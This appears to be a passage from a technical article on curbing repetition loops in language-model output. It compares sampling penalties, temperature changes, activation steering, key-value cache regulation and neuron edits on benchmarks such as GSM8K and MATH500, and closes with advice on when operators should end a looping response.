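Adding the count term to DRY turned some exact loops into repetition with small changes, which the loop detector doesn't count. The share of Qwen3-4B's responses that had no exact loop but had mostly near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2%. Counting both kinds of repetition, the share of repetitive responses still fell from 21.1% to 14.4%.

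### What the penalties cost

Penalties that prevent loops also discourage useful copying. For example, a mathematical derivation repeats expressions from one line to the next, and DRY penalizes matches as short as two tokens. The table shows the change in accuracy from the default sampler, in percentage points. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Model and test | DRY | Count term alone |
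|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | −14.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | −11.4 | −1.0 |

In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. The model lost 85 MATH500 problems under DRY, which is used to stop endless responses, and on 58 of them it ran out of tokens before finishing.

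Weidmann and colleagues found no meaningful loss on GSM8K, general knowledge or conversation tests with the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and concluded that DRY is safe to leave on by default in chat systems. The results for the smaller models don't support such a general recommendation. Model size and harder problems may explain the difference. DRY also looked back only 1,024 tokens in the large-model test, but Qwen3-4B still scored 9.2 points below its default on MATH500 when Chen and Wang used that setting.

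The effect on requested repetition is even worse. When users asked for exact copies of a text, completion fell from more than 90% by default to about 10% with DRY in both models, and adding the count term to DRY made little difference. On a stricter set of copying tasks, using the count term alone recovered about half of the loss caused by DRY.

Ten other tasks required copying a fixed note into every record. Under DRY, both models scored zero on all ten, and they inserted extra spaces into later copies of the note. A safety warning that must appear word for word in several places could fail in the same way.

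The count term alone is therefore better for reasoning and copying, while DRY with the count term is better for long lists of new items. On four of the five models, the share of requested items produced was 4.2 to 6.5 percentage points lower with the count term alone than with DRY.

These experiments kept the penalties on for the whole response. Switching one on only after an alarm should leave most healthy text unaffected, but a rollback that deletes the copies also deletes the matches that DRY and the count term depend on, so the penalty starts again from zero. The software could store the deleted span outside the context and temporarily ban its exact continuation, much as a harness can ban a failed tool call.

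Raising the temperature is another temporary option. Suppose each token in a 12-token loop has a probability of 0.999, with a single alternative and no truncation. The chance of leaving the loop during the next copy is about 1.2% at a temperature of 1 and 31% at a temperature of 2. Such a high temperature can make ordinary text incoherent, so the operator should return to the usual settings soon after the loop breaks. If the software truncates before applying the temperature, raising it has no effect at positions where truncation leaves only one token.

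### Remedies inside the model

Wei and colleagues tested whether activation steering could move a model away from bad text. They built a steering vector from the difference between Conrad's paragraphs and degenerate passages. Steering all the time raised the share of clean continuations by only 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance. Adding the vector during retries worked no better than retrying without it.

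Stronger steering made the text much worse. When the model continued degenerate passages, the judge rated 83% of its continuations as clean without steering, 78% with the weakest steering and 10% with the strongest. The probe still indicated that strong steering in the middle layers had succeeded, so an operator who relied on it alone would have chosen settings that ruined the text.

*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* describes a method that modifies the value half of the key-value cache. Before a loop, some directions in the values start to change very slowly from token to token. The software estimates how strongly each direction persists, on a scale where 1 means almost no change, and weakens those above 0.8. It doesn't modify the keys, because that would alter which earlier tokens the model attends to.

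In the main test, Qwen3-4B-Base continued a text about the philosopher Heidegger for 1,000 tokens. The share of continuations that avoided collapse rose from 8% to 56% at a temperature of 0.7, and from 5% to 33% when the randomness of each choice was held very low. Weakening random directions by the same amount helped less. Among texts that did not collapse, judge models found no clear difference in quality.

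The software ran this method from the start, so the results show prevention rather than recovery from an established loop. The main measure of collapse is geometric and doesn't count loops directly. The method needs access to the model's cache, and the paper leaves the method's effect on safety behavior to future work.

Developers can also edit the model's weights before deployment. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* studies Gemma 4 models that fail on long lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for every remaining entry. Reversing the effect of one neuron removed all 13 loops on the prompts the researchers used to choose the edit.

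On new prompts and random seeds, the same edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4 out of 96 responses. It fixed five responses but caused loops in three others, and the number of responses that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81. Larger edits worked better overall. Across four models, edits that changed between two and 1,062 neurons or disabled three expert modules reduced loops from 46 to 12 out of 384 responses. For one of the models, however, the chosen edit did no better than random edits of the same size.

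Removing a loop often did not produce a finished answer. In a separate test, an edit to Qwen3.5-4B removed the detected repetition from 111 responses, but 54 of them still ran to the token limit. Additional training removed every detected loop in that test, but 113 of the 181 repaired responses still reached the limit. Longer training brought some loops back and sharply reduced six of seven ability scores.

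With longer output limits, the two largest Gemma models often replaced exact loops with endless self-correction. One generated "I am looping" while repeatedly returning to the same episode title. An edit that suppresses repetition can't supply a fact missing from the model. The paper also cites research in which a single neuron controlled refusals, so developers should repeat their safety tests after any edit of this kind.

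### Ending the response

Each remedy is itself an intervention, so operators should test it on healthy responses as well as looping ones. They should record task completion, exact copying and safety as well as loops. They should also limit the number of attempts. *LoopGuard* reports that three to five interventions are typical, so one attempt may be too few, but this doesn't establish the best limit.

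Repair makes the most sense when the response was useful before the loop and the software can return to a point before the loop began. Ending the response is better when the task has no solution, the model lacks the necessary facts, or the operator can't safely lift the intervention sustaining the loop. Ending it is also better when a hidden error would cause serious harm, because a repaired JSON file may omit records and a repaired set of instructions may contain a changed number.

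The software should write the closing message, since a model that has just produced a long stretch of broken text may not write a clear one. For the constellation list, it could display "This response stopped at entry 47 of 88 because the text began to repeat. The remaining entries are missing." The software should remove the repeated text from the display and send only the text before the loop to the model on the next turn.
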